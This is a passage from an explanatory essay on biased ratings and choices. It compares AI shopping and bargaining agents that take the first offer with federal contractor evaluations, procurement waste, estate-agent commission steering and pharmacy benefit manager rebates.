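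One test varied the order in which proposals arrived. Agents chose the first proposal 60 to 100 per cent of the time and almost never chose the third. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for the business that replies first. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first proposal every time in some conditions. GPT-4.1 was the least biased when it hired contractors, but it still chose the first proposal 60 per cent of the time and the third 13 per cent. The order of businesses in the search results hardly affected the stronger models.

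These percentages alone do not show that customers lost anything, because an agent that takes the first of several equally good offers gives up nothing. The loss depends on how much the offers differ in quality. If quality follows a bell curve and is unrelated to speed, the best of three offers is on average 0.85 standard deviations better than the first to arrive. Favoring the first offer would also lead businesses to spend money on answering faster instead of cooking better.

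In another experiment, raising the number of search results from three to a hundred did reduce the total benefit to customers, by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models wrote to only a few businesses however many they could see. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted every business on the list, but contacting more businesses was not associated with better results. Bansal and colleagues suspect that longer lists led agents to contact more unsuitable businesses, some of which then replied first.

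These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and tests of newer ones give mixed results. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.6-Sol, set to reason at length, in an online shop with 2,112 products on 88 pages of results. Exactly one product was best for the user. In a neutral version of the shop, the model bought it in 90 per cent of trials. In a version that promoted other products, it failed in all 50 trials, each time stopping on the first page and buying something that met the basic requirements. The model could evidently find the best product, but it misjudged when it had seen enough. In a smaller shop with about 70 products per task and the same kinds of promotion, more reasoning raised its success rate from 52 to 90 per cent.

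Whether an agent compares options may depend on how they reach it. *MemoryArena* (2026) describes a shopping task in which GPT-5-mini bought the first plausible moisturiser for $19.99, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash looked further down the list and found a suitable one for $13.45. Yet Sonnet 4.5 was among the models that took the first proposal every time in some of the Microsoft tests. A single purchase is only an illustration, but the difference may arise because an agent given a list can see the other products, whereas an agent with one proposal in its inbox has to wait for others that may never come.

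*PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) likewise showed models two or three hotels at once. Of the 28 models tested, 23, including GPT-5.4, did not simply pick by position. The other five, all small models with downloadable weights, nearly always took the first hotel shown. None of these 2026 tests varied the order in which sellers replied, so they don't show whether the newer models still favour the first proposal.

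### Paid to stop, or stopping without pay

An estate agent knows how to wait for a better offer, and does so when selling her own house, but she lacks a reason to do it for a client. The AI agents had no stake in a fast sale, and Bansal and colleagues attribute the customers' losses to mistakes rather than conflicting interests. In the terms used for the hospital ward, the estate agent does not value the better result enough, while the AI agent does not look for it.

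The two causes need different fixes. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Sol establish what the user wanted before it browsed and verify its decision before it paid. In the large shop with promotions, its success rate rose from zero to 80 per cent. An estate agent who followed the same procedure would learn more about the market but would still earn only $150 from an extra $10,000 on the sale price.

An AI agent may, however, have acquired something like an incentive during training. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) describes an AI seller with three potential buyers, who opened with bids between $9.00 and $10.50. Before special training, the seller pursued the buyer who bid $10.50 and never approached the other two. That buyer could pay up to $25.40, but one of the others could have paid $40.11. The paper links this behavior to language models' common tendency to be agreeable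 and close any deal.

After training in bargaining, the seller first quoted its list price of $34.99 to all three buyers. The buyer with the most money then raised its bid from $10.45 to $18.00, while the others barely changed theirs. Training can therefore teach a model to keep looking for a better deal. The origin of its earlier habit of stopping early is less clear. If previous training rewarded models more for finishing a task than for finishing it well, the habit would have a cause much like the estate agent's commission, but these experiments did not examine that.

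The Microsoft experiments recorded payments but not ratings. If a platform counted each payment as a vote for the seller, its scores would largely measure how fast sellers reply, and sellers who reply late would remain unknown. In the search model of Lucier and colleagues, each customer examines firms from most to least promising and buys from the first one that passes every check, so the market gets no feedback on the firms further down.

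Written ratings might not reveal the problem either. An AI agent asked to grade the restaurant that replied first could honestly give it full marks if the food was right and the price was as agreed. The grade would be accurate, but it would leave out the cheaper restaurant that replied a minute later.

The end user is in a similar position. A home seller who accepts a quick deal never sees the offer that would have come ten days later. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) shows how little people may notice. For one week, AI agents traded the belongings of 69 Anthropic employees in four parallel versions of a market. In two versions, each person was randomly assigned either the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 as their agent. On average, Opus sold the same items for $2.68 more than Haiku did and paid $2.45 less when buying. The median price was $12. In one case, Opus got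 $65 for a broken folding bike that Haiku sold to the same buyer for $38.

These losses came from weaker bargaining, not specifically from haste, but they help show whether users can tell when an agent has served them badly. Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning fair to both sides. Deals by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku averaged 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them.

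## Procurement officers who want to avoid trouble

US government purchasing staff must record written ratings of suppliers in the Contractor Performance Assessment Reporting System (CPARS), a database covering firms that do anything from overhauling aircraft to cutting grass. Officials complete about 120,000 evaluations a year, according to *CPARS Ratings and Trends (2023)*, a report by HigherGov, which sells market data to contractors. In 1994 Congress directed agencies to consider past performance when they award contracts, and CPARS supplies much of the evidence.

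### How a contractor gets its grades

*42.1503 Procedures* (2026) sets out how federal agencies evaluate contractors. It is part of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for federal purchasing. Each agency decides who writes the evaluation. If it names nobody, the contracting officer, who handles the contract for the government, is responsible. In the Defense Department, the writer is often a program manager, who runs the project the contractor works on. Agencies are supposed to collect views from technical and contracting staff and, "where appropriate", from end users. A federal hospital may therefore ask patients or nurses about its cleaning firm, but it does not have to.

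The evaluation covers quality, schedule, and management or business relations. It also covers cost control unless the price is fixed, and on some contracts the use of small subcontractors. Grading quality separately from business relations should help a later buyer tell a firm with clean wards from one with tidy invoices. Each area gets a written explanation and one of five grades:

| Grade | Performance | What the official has to show |
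|---|---|---|
| Exceptional | Exceeds many requirements | Several significant events that benefited the government, or one very large one |
| Very Good | Exceeds some requirements | One significant event that benefited the government |
| Satisfactory | Meets requirements | Only minor problems, or major ones that the contractor overcame without affecting the contract |
| Marginal | Misses some requirements | A significant event that the contractor had trouble overcoming, and its effect on the government |
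| Unsatisfactory | Misses most requirements | Several such events, or one very serious one |

The contractor then has 14 days to comment or send more information. If it disagrees with the evaluation, someone above the contracting officer reviews the dispute, but the agency makes the final decision. Officials awarding other contracts use the evaluation for three years after the work ends, or six years for construction. During that time only government staff and the contractor may see it. If a cleaning firm gets a good grade despite leaving a hospital ward dirty, the patients there cannot see the grade or object to it.

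According to HigherGov, a contractor that is still unhappy can file a formal claim against an unfair evaluation and, if the agency denies it, appeal to a contract appeals board or the Court of Federal Claims.

### What a low grade costs the official

Suppose the purchasing officer who gave Firm A a 5 works at a federal hospital and learns that the firm has left several wards dirty. To grade the firm's quality as Marginal, the officer has to describe a significant problem and explain how it affected the government. The officer should also cite a document that notified the firm of the failure, such as a deficiency report, but an officer who has kept relations pleasant by settling problems by phone all year may not have one. The officer then faces the firm's rebuttal, a review by a superior and perhaps a legal claim. The officer could avoid most of this work by grading the firm Satisfactory.

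Hawkins (2014), in *The Efficacy of the Government's Use of Past Performance Information*, interviewed eight officials from one military service about writing evaluations. On average, an evaluation took nearly two weeks of one person's work. One official said contractors pushed so hard over wording that the text ended up "watered down". Another had just taken over a program and knew little about the contractor's work, so asked the contractor what it wanted in the evaluation and sent it a draft for approval. The official later admitted that some claims had no support.

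Some officials were lenient because they thought it unfair to mark a firm down for a single failure, or feared that a low grade would shut it out of future government work. Hawkins also found that officials could identify with a program and avoid recording failures that would make it look bad. Sometimes the government was partly to blame for poor work because it had defined its requirements badly or communicated poorly with the contractor.

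Fear of a dispute can also make evaluations more accurate. Managers in one division demanded concrete examples for every judgement so that they could defend the evaluation if the contractor challenged it. An official elsewhere had spoken to a contractor several times a week, and the contractor accepted several lower marks without protest because none was a surprise. Hawkins also found grades that were too low, as some officials used them as a threat or as revenge, especially when the government could not easily change contractors. The eight officials came from Hawkins's own contacts, so the interviews help explain why grades are inaccurate but not how often.

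High grades also take some work, because the official has to describe specific achievements. But the contractor will gladly supply examples and has no reason to dispute the result. Hawkins notes that some contractors write their own evaluations and offer them to the officials who are supposed to grade them. A Satisfactory requires the least evidence, since the official doesn't have to show that anything remarkable happened. An official who mainly wants to finish the evaluation would probably give a Satisfactory, or something higher if the contractor pressed for it.

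### Missing reports and weak explanations

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the system in 2009. Hawkins cites GAO's finding that officials often inflated grades to avoid conflict with contractors, and its estimate that only 31 per cent of the contracts that needed an evaluation had one. GAO did not measure how much officials inflated the grades.

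*Determining the Value of Contractor Performance Assessment Reporting System (CPARS) Narratives* (Black, Henley and Clute, 2014) describes a GAO study that reviewed 62 invitations to bid and interviewed 121 contracting officials. Past performance was seldom the main reason for an award, which depended more on factors such as cost or technical approach. Most officials were reluctant to rely on it more, partly because they doubted that the information was reliable. Similarly, four of the six officials who discussed the question in Hawkins's interviews thought that past evaluations had little or no influence on awards, although most thought that evaluations motivated contractors.

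These doubts give officials less reason to write an honest low grade. The official who writes it has to deal with the dispute, while the benefit goes to a later buyer in another office, who may not trust the grade enough to use it.

Agencies have since become better at completing evaluations. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Summary of Audits on Assessing Contractor Performance* (2017) reports that the Defense Department completed 74 per cent of its evaluations on time in 2016, up from 21 per cent in 2008. But when auditors examined 238 evaluations from 18 offices, they found that officials had not prepared 200 of them as the rules required. Some evaluations did not explain the grades adequately, some left out required areas, and some described the contract too vaguely. Officials had also finished 83 of the evaluations late, by an average of 73 days.

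The auditors blamed poor training, weak review, and software that let officials submit grades without an explanation. The department proposed changing the software to require an explanation for each grade, and the board in charge of the system approved the change in April 2017. The auditors did not choose the evaluations at random, so the failure rate of 84 per cent may not hold for the whole department. They also checked whether the evaluations complied with the rules, and a badly explained grade can still be correct.

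Black and colleagues come closer to showing how officials treat good and bad grades differently. They read the explanations in 715 evaluations of Army service contracts, only 22 of which contained a Marginal or Unsatisfactory grade in any area. The explanations in all 22 were based on objective facts, compared with about 77 per cent of the rest. Every grade was explained in 95 per cent of the 22, compared with 81 per cent of the others. But 14 per cent of the 22 contained phrases that official guidance warns against, such as "in our opinion", compared with 3 per cent of the others.

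Twenty-two evaluations are a small sample, but the greater use of facts is what we would expect if officials have to defend only their low grades. Alternatively, officials may give low grades only when they already have plenty of evidence. Either way, an undocumented failure is unlikely to lead to a low grade.

Even an evaluation that follows the guidance may reveal little about the work. As an example of adequate detail, Black and colleagues reproduce an evaluation that rates a contractor Very Good in every area. The official justified the cost control rating by writing that the contractor "has historically produced accurate invoices", and the business relations rating by writing that the government had never had difficulty resolving an issue with the firm. The quality entry praises the contractor's quality control program but gives no measurements, although the closing comments mention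 positive feedback from customers. Much of this evaluation could also describe Firm A.

### Few failures and many Satisfactory grades

HigherGov calculated that in each year since 2015, fewer than 2 per cent of contractors had received a Marginal or Unsatisfactory grade. The Army figure, which counted a low grade in any of six areas, was 3 per cent. Because low grades are so rare, a buyer may learn little from a record without one.

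Suppose one contractor in ten does poor work and officials give a low grade to one in five of those. Low grades then go to 2 per cent of all contractors, which is close to the real figure. Of every 98 contractors with clean evaluations, 8 are poor, so a buyer who sees a clean evaluation should lower their estimate of the chance that the contractor is poor only from 10 per cent to 8.2 per cent. If poor contractors did poor work every time and officials graded independently, five clean evaluations would lower that chance to 3.5 per cent. But if the same poor contractors always escape low grades because they are quick to call their lawyers, the chance stays at 8.2 per cent however many evaluations there are.

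Poor work may also be rare. Agencies try to hire firms that will perform well, and the rules allow a Satisfactory rating for a contractor that had a major problem but recovered without affecting the contract. But independent checks can find many failures among firms that are winning contracts, as the first audits at Acea, a utility in Rome, did. Those audits checked individual items, whereas a CPARS grade sums up a whole area of a contract, so the results are not directly comparable.

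Contractors have the opposite complaint, that officials grade good work as Satisfactory. HigherGov found that more than half of the grades in many areas were Satisfactory. The number of Very Good and Exceptional grades had fallen for over a decade, though the decline slowed or reversed in many areas in 2021 and 2022. These figures fit a wish to avoid trouble better than the idea that officials only wanted to please contractors, in which case we would expect more top grades. Officials who want to avoid trouble have reason to avoid both low grades, which start disputes, and high ones, which require a list of achievements.

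Some of these contractors may also have received the correct grade. The scale measures performance against the contract, so a firm that does exactly what it promised, and does it well, earns a Satisfactory. Under the rules, officials may not give a lower grade just because a firm did no more than the contract required. HigherGov suggests that grades rose recently because agencies shifted from choosing the cheapest acceptable bid to weighing quality against price. The timing fits, but HigherGov did not test whether officials had become more generous for other reasons.

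Whatever the cause, later buyers have trouble telling contractors apart. If Firm A's wards are barely acceptable and Firm B's are spotless, both may get a Satisfactory for quality. If Firm B is also more demanding to deal with, it might get a lower grade for business relations and look like the worse choice.

None of these studies compares the grades with an independent measure of what the users received. For hospital cleaning, this would require infection rates or bacterial counts from wards under the same contracts. The Acea study comes nearest, but its scores came from auditors who inspected the work, so it does not show whether a purchasing officer's impression would have predicted fewer power cuts. The evidence supports the view that officials avoid giving low grades, but it does not show how much worse off the users are as a result.

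### What the 2025 and 2026 reforms changed

In 2025 both houses of Congress considered replacing the Defense Department's graded evaluations with a list of failures, which the trade news site ExecutiveGov called a "negative-only" system. According to SmallGovCon's *2026 NDAA*, an analysis of the annual defence bill, the aim was a simpler record of negative events that officials could verify and measure objectively.

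A record of this kind would have spared officials from having to explain good grades in writing. Facts are also harder to dispute than opinions, as Hawkins's interviewees found. But every entry would have counted against the contractor, so an official who wanted to avoid trouble could have left the record empty. Later buyers would have had to guess whether an empty record meant good work or a reluctant official, just as eBay shoppers have to guess what a silent buyer thought. Congress left the plan out of the final act, which the president signed on 18 December 2025, according to the law firm PilieroMazza. The act did let defence buyers consider more kinds of past performance, to help small firms and newcomers compete.

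Under the FAR, the general federal purchasing rules, agencies have to evaluate contracts above the simplified acquisition threshold, below which simpler purchasing rules apply. A rule in the Federal Register (2025) raised this threshold from $250,000 to $350,000. A $300,000 cleaning contract would previously have needed an evaluation, but now generally would not. This saves officials work, but it leaves later buyers with no evaluations of many smaller contracts.

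The government also began rewriting the whole FAR in 2025. A notice from the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for many agencies, describes the changes to the part that covers CPARS. The new text puts more emphasis on evaluating contractors and lets agencies use past performance information at other stages of a purchase, not only when choosing a contractor. This may make evaluations more useful, but it will also give contractors more reason to fight a low grade.

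Nearly all agencies first adopted these changes as temporary departures from the FAR, and the permanent rules are following in stages. Wiley's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026) describes the first four of twelve planned proposals, published in June 2026. They cover 20 parts of the FAR, but not the part on contractor evaluations. The published FAR text of March 2026 still contained the five grades, the 14 days for comments and the review by a superior. None of the reforms described here makes a low grade easier to give or requires officials to ask end users about the work.

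### An easy life compared with bribes

In theory, a procurement officer's desire to avoid trouble can distort a supplier's rating as much as an equally strong desire for kickbacks. Which motive costs the public more in practice depends largely on how common each is. The best evidence on this comes from the prices that public buyers pay.

*Active and Passive Waste in Government Spending* (Bandiera, Prat and Valletti, 2009) divides overspending in Italy into two kinds. Active waste benefits the official, for example through a bribe. Passive waste brings the official no benefit and occurs when officials lack the skill or incentive to find a good price, or when rules make purchasing cumbersome. An officer who accepts a high price to avoid an argument benefits a little, but the waste is still mostly passive, because the underlying problem is that the officer has no reason to try harder.

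One study compared the prices that 208 public bodies paid for 21 standard goods, such as paper and laptops, between 2000 and 2005. Some bodies consistently paid more than others for equivalent goods. If all of them had paid as little as the body at the tenth percentile, spending would have fallen by 21 per cent. Central government bodies paid at least 22 per cent more than semi-autonomous ones such as universities and health authorities.

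High prices alone do not show whether an official is corrupt or careless. "Active and Passive Waste in Government Spending" separates the two using deals that Italy's national purchasing agency, Consip, negotiated for certain goods at certain times. When a deal was available, public bodies could buy at Consip's price instead of finding their own supplier. An official who overpays in return for bribes has a reason to avoid Consip, because buying at its price brings no bribe. An official who overpays through lack of skill or effort has every reason to use it, because it offers a better price for less work. The bodies that paid most on their own tended to be the ones that turned to Consip, and an estimated 83 per cent of the waste was passive, meaning that officials gained nothing from it.

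This estimate assumes that officials could not collect bribes on Consip purchases, and it covers only standard goods, for which anyone can look up a fair price. An investigator who looked only for bribes would have missed most of the loss on these goods. Bribery may account for more of the waste in construction or consulting, where inflated prices are easier to hide.

The Italian study compared existing public bodies, whereas *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (2021), by Bandiera, Prat, Michael Best and Adnan Khan, reports an experiment run with the government of Punjab, Pakistan, and 600 procurement officers in 26 districts. The officers normally needed approval from government accountants, who could demand more documents or delay a purchase. The researchers randomly gave some officers more freedom from these checks, offered some a bonus for getting good value, gave some both,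 and left the rest as they were.

Greater freedom alone reduced prices by 9 per cent with no loss of quality. The effect was larger where the accountants tended to hold up approvals until the end of the financial year. Bonuses had little effect, except where the accountants did not delay. Officers evidently could find better prices, but slow approvals hindered their purchases, and a bonus was little help when they could not complete one. The fall in prices also suggests that the officers did not mainly want bribes, since loosening the checks on them should then have raised prices.

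This result suggests some caution about adding reviews to CPARS. A reviewer may catch an inflated grade, but each extra review also makes a low grade more trouble to give. Three of the six officials Hawkins asked had seen superiors change grades or explanations, and one described three layers of review before the contractor saw the evaluation. But the Punjab experiment measured prices, not ratings, so it cannot show that fewer reviews would make grades more honest.

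Other evidence suggests that corruption can be expensive too. *The Role of Wages and Auditing during a Crackdown on Corruption* (Di Tella and Schargrodsky, 2003) studied what public hospitals in Buenos Aires paid for basic supplies such as medical alcohol. In 1996 a new city government began collecting and comparing the prices each hospital paid. Prices fell by 15 per cent in the first nine months, then rose again but stayed 10 per cent below their original level. Since the hospitals bought the same goods, the fall gives an estimate of how much they had been overpaying.

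Di Tella and Schargrodsky did not observe any bribes, so they looked for indirect evidence by comparing purchasing officers' pay with the prices their hospitals paid. A good salary gives an officer more to lose by being caught, but it deters bribery only when getting caught is possible but not certain. At the height of the crackdown, when officers could expect close scrutiny, higher pay made no difference to prices. Once scrutiny eased, hospitals with better-paid officers paid lower prices. This pattern fits bribery, although some of the initial fall in prices may have come from honest officers who started comparing prices only when they knew someone was checking.

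## Raters paid by suppliers: home-sale commissions and drug rebates

An estate agent who works for a buyer decides which homes the buyer sees, but in the United States has usually been paid a share of the seller's commission. Until 2024, agents could look up the share offered on each home in a shared database, but buyers could not. A listing agent gains from almost any quick sale, whereas a buyer's agent could earn more by favouring particular homes. A 2.5 per cent commission on a $500,000 home gives the buyer's agency $12,500. The agent typically keeps 60 per cent of that, or $7,500, but would get only $6,000 if the commission were 2 per cent. An agent who steers a client away from a home because it offers a lower commission is implicitly giving it a poor rating, for a reason the client cannot see.

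Barwick, Pathak and Wong (2017), in *Conflicts of Interest and Steering in Residential Brokerage*, looked for the effects in 653,475 Boston-area listings from 1998 to 2011. About 59 per cent offered the buyer's agency 2.5 per cent, and 31 per cent offered 2 per cent. Listings that offered less than 2.5 per cent were 9 percentage points less likely to sell than others in the same market and year. The gap was the same when the researchers compared listings of the same home at higher and lower commissions. It narrowed to 5 points when they also controlled for the quality of the agent and agency and for the seller's patience, which they judged from the asking price. Of the listings in this part of the study, 56 per cent sold. Low-commission homes that sold took about eight days (12 per cent) longer and fetched roughly the same price.

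A low commission may also discourage the listing agent, who usually earns the same percentage as the buyer's agent. Barwick and colleagues therefore compared homes that would earn the same listing agent nearly the same amount. A $500,000 home at 2 per cent and a $400,000 home at 2.5 per cent both bring in $10,000, so the agent has equal reason to work on each. The low-commission homes were still 5 percentage points less likely to sell. The gap was 7 points among listings by the same owner, so it is not explained by patient owners who pick a cheap agency and hold out for a high price. The effect also grew with the size of the discount. Compared with homes that offered more than 2.5 per cent, those that offered exactly 2.5 per cent were 3 points less likely to sell, and those that offered less were 8 points less likely.

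This is good evidence of steering, although nobody recorded which homes the agents showed. It measures the harm to sellers better than the harm to buyers. Buyers probably did not overpay, since prices were about the same, but some may have missed a home they would have liked more. The study also found that new agencies that started with low commissions were less likely to reach the top quarter by revenue. Cutting commissions was a poor way to win business when rival agents had to bring the buyers and took their pay from those commissions.

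The National Association of Realtors, the main trade body for US estate agents, changed these arrangements to settle lawsuits by home sellers. The March 2024 settlement cost the association $418 million and bars listing agents from advertising a buyer's agent's commission in the shared databases. Since August 2024, before touring a home, buyers have also had to sign an agreement that sets their agent's pay, and the agent cannot collect more than that amount from anyone. An agent who has agreed to 2.5 per cent therefore gains nothing extra if a seller offers 3 per cent. If a seller offers only 2 per cent, the buyer may have to make up the difference, and so has a reason to ask about the seller's offer.

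Sellers can still offer a commission outside the databases, and the average commission has barely changed. The property company Redfin put it at 2.43 per cent in the second quarter of 2025, compared with 2.38 per cent a year earlier. Steering depends on differences in commission between homes, so the average can't show whether it has declined. That would take data on individual listings, like those from Boston.

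### How a rebate divides the money

A home buyer gets no share of the commission that can influence the agent. In US drug benefits, by contrast, the intermediary shares the supplier's payment with its client, which can give the client interests that conflict with the end user's.

The intermediary is a pharmacy benefit manager (PBM), which an insurer or employer hires to run the drug part of its health plan. The PBM draws up a formulary, the list of drugs the plan covers, and usually sorts them into tiers. A place on the "preferred" tier is an explicit rating that affects what patients pay and what doctors prescribe, and a patient could easily take it for a medical judgement. Committees of doctors and pharmacists assess how well the drugs work, but when several treat a condition about equally well, the PBM can choose which to prefer on financial grounds.

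A drug's manufacturer sets its list price, which is the price before any discounts. The manufacturer may pay the PBM a rebate after each sale, often in return for a good place on the formulary. The list price minus the rebate is the net price. The PBM passes most of the rebate to the plan and keeps the rest. Many patients pay a percentage of the list price at the pharmacy, so the rebate does not reduce their payment.

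Take two equivalent drugs. Drug A has a list price of $500 and a rebate of $300, of which the PBM keeps 10 per cent. Drug B costs $180 and has no rebate. The patient pays 20 per cent of the list price in either case. For drug A, that means the patient pays $100 at the pharmacy and the plan pays $400. The manufacturer then sends the PBM $300, and the PBM keeps $30 and gives the plan $270:

| | Drug A | Drug B |
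|---|---|---|
| List price | $500 | $180 |
| Rebate | $300 | $0 |
| Net price | $200 | $180 |
| Patient pays | $100 | $36 |
| Plan pays, after its share of the rebate | $130 | $144 |
| PBM earns | $30 | $0 |

*Illustrative figures, which leave out the pharmacy's and wholesaler's margins.*

By preferring drug A to drug B, the PBM earns $30 and saves the plan $14, but the patient pays $64 more. The patient and the plan together pay $230 for A, compared with $180 for B. An employer who checked the PBM's work would find that it had saved the plan money. The remaining conflict is between the employer, as the PBM's client, and the patient.

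With these prices, the plan prefers drug A once the rebate exceeds $284, but drug A is cheaper for the plan and patient combined only when the rebate exceeds $356. Between those figures, the plan saves money by choosing drug A, while the plan and patient together pay more.

Many plans also have a deductible, an amount patients must spend each year before the plan starts to pay. A patient who has not yet reached it would pay the full $500 for drug A, while the plan would pay nothing and still receive its $270. The list price does not affect what patients pay at the counter if they pay a fixed sum per prescription, such as $30. The plan may also use its savings to lower premiums. The patient on drug A then gets a small part of the money back, and members who take no drugs get most of it.

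### Whether rebates raise list prices

The manufacturer of drug A receives $200 after the rebate, and it could receive the same amount by charging $200 and paying no rebate. Here is what would happen to everyone else if it did, or if it raised both the list price and the rebate:

| List price of drug A | Rebate | Patient pays | Plan pays | PBM earns | Manufacturer receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
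| $200 | $0 | $40 | $160 | $0 | $200 |
| $500 | $300 | $100 | $130 | $30 | $200 |
| $700 | $500 | $140 | $110 | $50 | $200 |

A manufacturer that cut its price to $200 would save the patient $60 but cost the plan and the PBM $30 each. Its drug might then lose its place on the formulary to a rival with a higher price and a bigger rebate. Each $100 added to both the list price and the rebate costs the patient another $20, which the plan and the PBM split equally.

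In Inderst and Ottaviani's theory, suppliers with low costs can afford the largest commissions, so a large commission may indicate an efficient supplier. A large rebate need not indicate an efficient manufacturer, because the manufacturer can pay for it by raising the drug's list price, as in the table. A drug with a large rebate may then be a worse choice for the patient even when it is medically as good as its rivals.

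*The Association Between Drug Rebates and List Prices* (2020), by University of Southern California researchers led by Neeraj Sood, compared changes in rebates and list prices for brand-name drugs between 2015 and 2018. A $1 increase in the rebate was associated with a $1.17 increase in the list price, close to the dollar-for-dollar pattern in the table. This association does not show which change caused the other. PBMs may have demanded larger rebates and pushed list prices up, or manufacturers may have raised prices for their own reasons and then had to offer larger discounts to keep their customers. Either way, patients who paid a percentage of the list price paid more.

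In a later study by the same group, Karen Van Nuys and colleagues estimated that the average list price of 32 insulin products rose by 40 per cent between 2014 and 2018, while the amount that manufacturers received fell by 31 per cent. Out of every $100 spent on insulin after rebates, the manufacturers' share fell from about $70 to $47, and the PBMs' share rose from about $6 to $14. These figures partly support the PBMs, since manufacturers received less for each dose. But much of that reduction went to PBMs and other firms between the manufacturer and the patient, and the list price, on which many patients' payments depended, went up.

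### What the Federal Trade Commission found

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer protection law, began studying PBMs in 2022 by ordering the six largest to provide documents and data. In an interim report in July 2024, its staff wrote that the three biggest PBMs, Caremark, Express Scripts and Optum Rx, had processed nearly 80 per cent of the 6.6 billion prescriptions that US pharmacies filled in 2023. All three belong to companies that also own large health insurers and pharmacies. A manufacturer that objects to one PBM's rebate demands therefore has few alternatives, and those PBMs may demand similar rebates.

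The report's most direct evidence on ratings came from rebate contracts, some of which expressly required the PBM to limit access to generic drugs or biosimilars (near-copies of biological drugs such as insulin). Both can be cheaper than the brand. The staff also found evidence that PBMs sometimes agreed to leave a cheaper competitor off the formulary in return for a larger rebate. A patient reading such a formulary cannot tell whether the PBM left the drug out for medical reasons or for money.

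These contracts show what some manufacturers were paying for, but not how often they paid for it or how much it cost patients. The commissioners voted 4 to 1 to release the report. *FTC PBM Study*, from the centre-right research group American Action Forum, criticised the report for lacking quantitative analysis and not considering the effects on competition and consumers. The FTC said that several PBMs had still not supplied everything it had ordered them to provide.

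A second FTC staff report, in January 2025, gave more figures but covered a different source of income. It examined 51 specialty generics, which are unbranded drugs for serious conditions such as cancer and HIV. Between 2017 and 2022, pharmacies owned by the three big PBMs' parent companies sold these drugs for $7.3 billion more than their estimated purchase cost. Not all of that was profit, since pharmacies have other costs. But the PBMs paid their own pharmacies more than they paid independent ones for nearly every one of these drugs. Those pharmacies also filled a disproportionate share of the prescriptions with markups above $1,000, which suggests that the PBMs may have steered profitable prescriptions to them.

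When a pharmacy benefit manager (PBM) chooses its own pharmacy, the supplier and the rater belong to the same company. No rebate or commission is needed, so a rule about rebates would not affect this arrangement. The PBMs earned an estimated additional $1.4 billion on the same drugs through spread pricing, charging the plan more for a drug than they paid the pharmacy.

### The insulin case

In September 2024 the FTC brought a case against the PBMs Caremark, Express Scripts and Optum Rx, and the affiliated companies that negotiate rebates for them. According to the law firm Mintz (2026), the complaint alleged that the PBMs encouraged insulin manufacturers to compete for places on the formulary by the size of their rebates rather than by net cost. The FTC alleged that from about 2012 the PBMs demanded ever larger rebates and fees in exchange for exclusive places. It also alleged that they kept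 part of the money and made it harder for patients to get versions of insulin with lower list prices.

The FTC's best-known example is Humalog, a brand of insulin made by Eli Lilly. BioPharma Dive reported that the FTC, in its complaint, put Humalog's average list price at $21 in 1999 and more than $274 in 2017, and blamed the increase partly on the PBMs. The comparison shows how much patients without good insurance came to pay, but it is weak evidence about the cause. It starts 13 years before the alleged demands began, and some of the increase must have come in those years.

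Optum Rx called the case baseless. UnitedHealth Group's *Optum Rx Responds to FTC Action* (2024) said that its negotiations had lowered the cost of insulin and that members of its clients' plans paid less than $18 a month on average. Since 2015 it had also offered employers a way to exempt insulin from high deductibles, which could reduce a member's payment to nothing. A high list price does not hurt a patient whose payment is fixed or zero. But the average can be low even if some patients, the ones the complaint was about, pay much more. If 19 members out of 20 pay $5 a month and the twentieth pays $250, the average is $17.25.

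The three PBMs also sued the FTC. Pifer Parduhn (2026), in *Court dismisses PBMs’ lawsuit against FTC following insulin settlements*, reported on 1 July that a court had dismissed that suit as the companies moved toward settlements. Because the companies are settling, no judge has decided whether the allegations in the insulin case are true. The managed-care journal AJMC (2026) noted that Express Scripts neither paid a fine nor admitted wrongdoing.

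### What Express Scripts and Caremark agreed to change

Express Scripts settled first, on 4 February 2026. The FTC's proposed order would require it to stop preferring a version of a drug with a high list price over an identical version with a low one on its standard formularies. Manufacturers sometimes sell the same drug at two list prices. In 2019, for example, Eli Lilly began selling an identical, unbranded version of Humalog at half the brand's list price. A PBM paid by rebate had reason to prefer the more expensive version.

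If drug B in the earlier example were a cheaper version of drug A from the same manufacturer, Express Scripts could no longer favour A for its rebate. This part of the order covers only identical products, so it would not apply if B were a different drug that worked equally well. Patients who could switch to a competitor's cheaper drug would have to rely on the rest of the settlement.

The rest of the settlement mostly concerns a "standard offering", a contract that Express Scripts must make available and promote to the insurers and employers that hire it. Under this contract, patients' payments depend on a drug's net cost, and the manufacturer's payments to Express Scripts do not depend on the list price. Clients can also give up rebate guarantees, in which a PBM promises a client a certain amount in rebates. The FTC expects the settlement to reduce patients' payments for drugs such as insulin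 by up to $7 billion over ten years.

That depends on clients choosing the new contract. The law firm Hogan Lovells warned that the reforms may have limited reach if most plans prefer other arrangements, and the example shows why some might. The plan now pays $130 for drug A. If the patient paid 20 per cent of the $200 net price instead of the $500 list price, the patient's payment would fall by $60, from $100 to $40, and the plan's cost would rise by the same amount, to $190. The plan could limit the increase by switching to drug B, but it would still pay $144, which is $14 more than it pays today. An employer may accept this to help sick employees, but one that judges its benefits manager by total drug spending has a reason to keep the old contract.

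Many employers choose a PBM with the help of a broker, and the PBM may be paying the broker too. The broker is then rating a supplier that pays it, and the employer may not know that its adviser has an interest in the result. The settlement requires Express Scripts to disclose such payments to its clients.

Caremark, which belongs to the pharmacy chain CVS, agreed to similar terms on 14 July 2026. Its standard contract must pass rebates on to patients at the pharmacy counter. Unless a client opts out in writing, Caremark must also provide programmes that cap what patients pay for insulin. The FTC estimates that the settlement "locks in place" up to $8.5 billion in savings over ten years and adds as much as $4.5 billion from rebates at the counter. The phrase "locks in place" suggests that part of the $8.5 billion may come from things Caremark was already doing.

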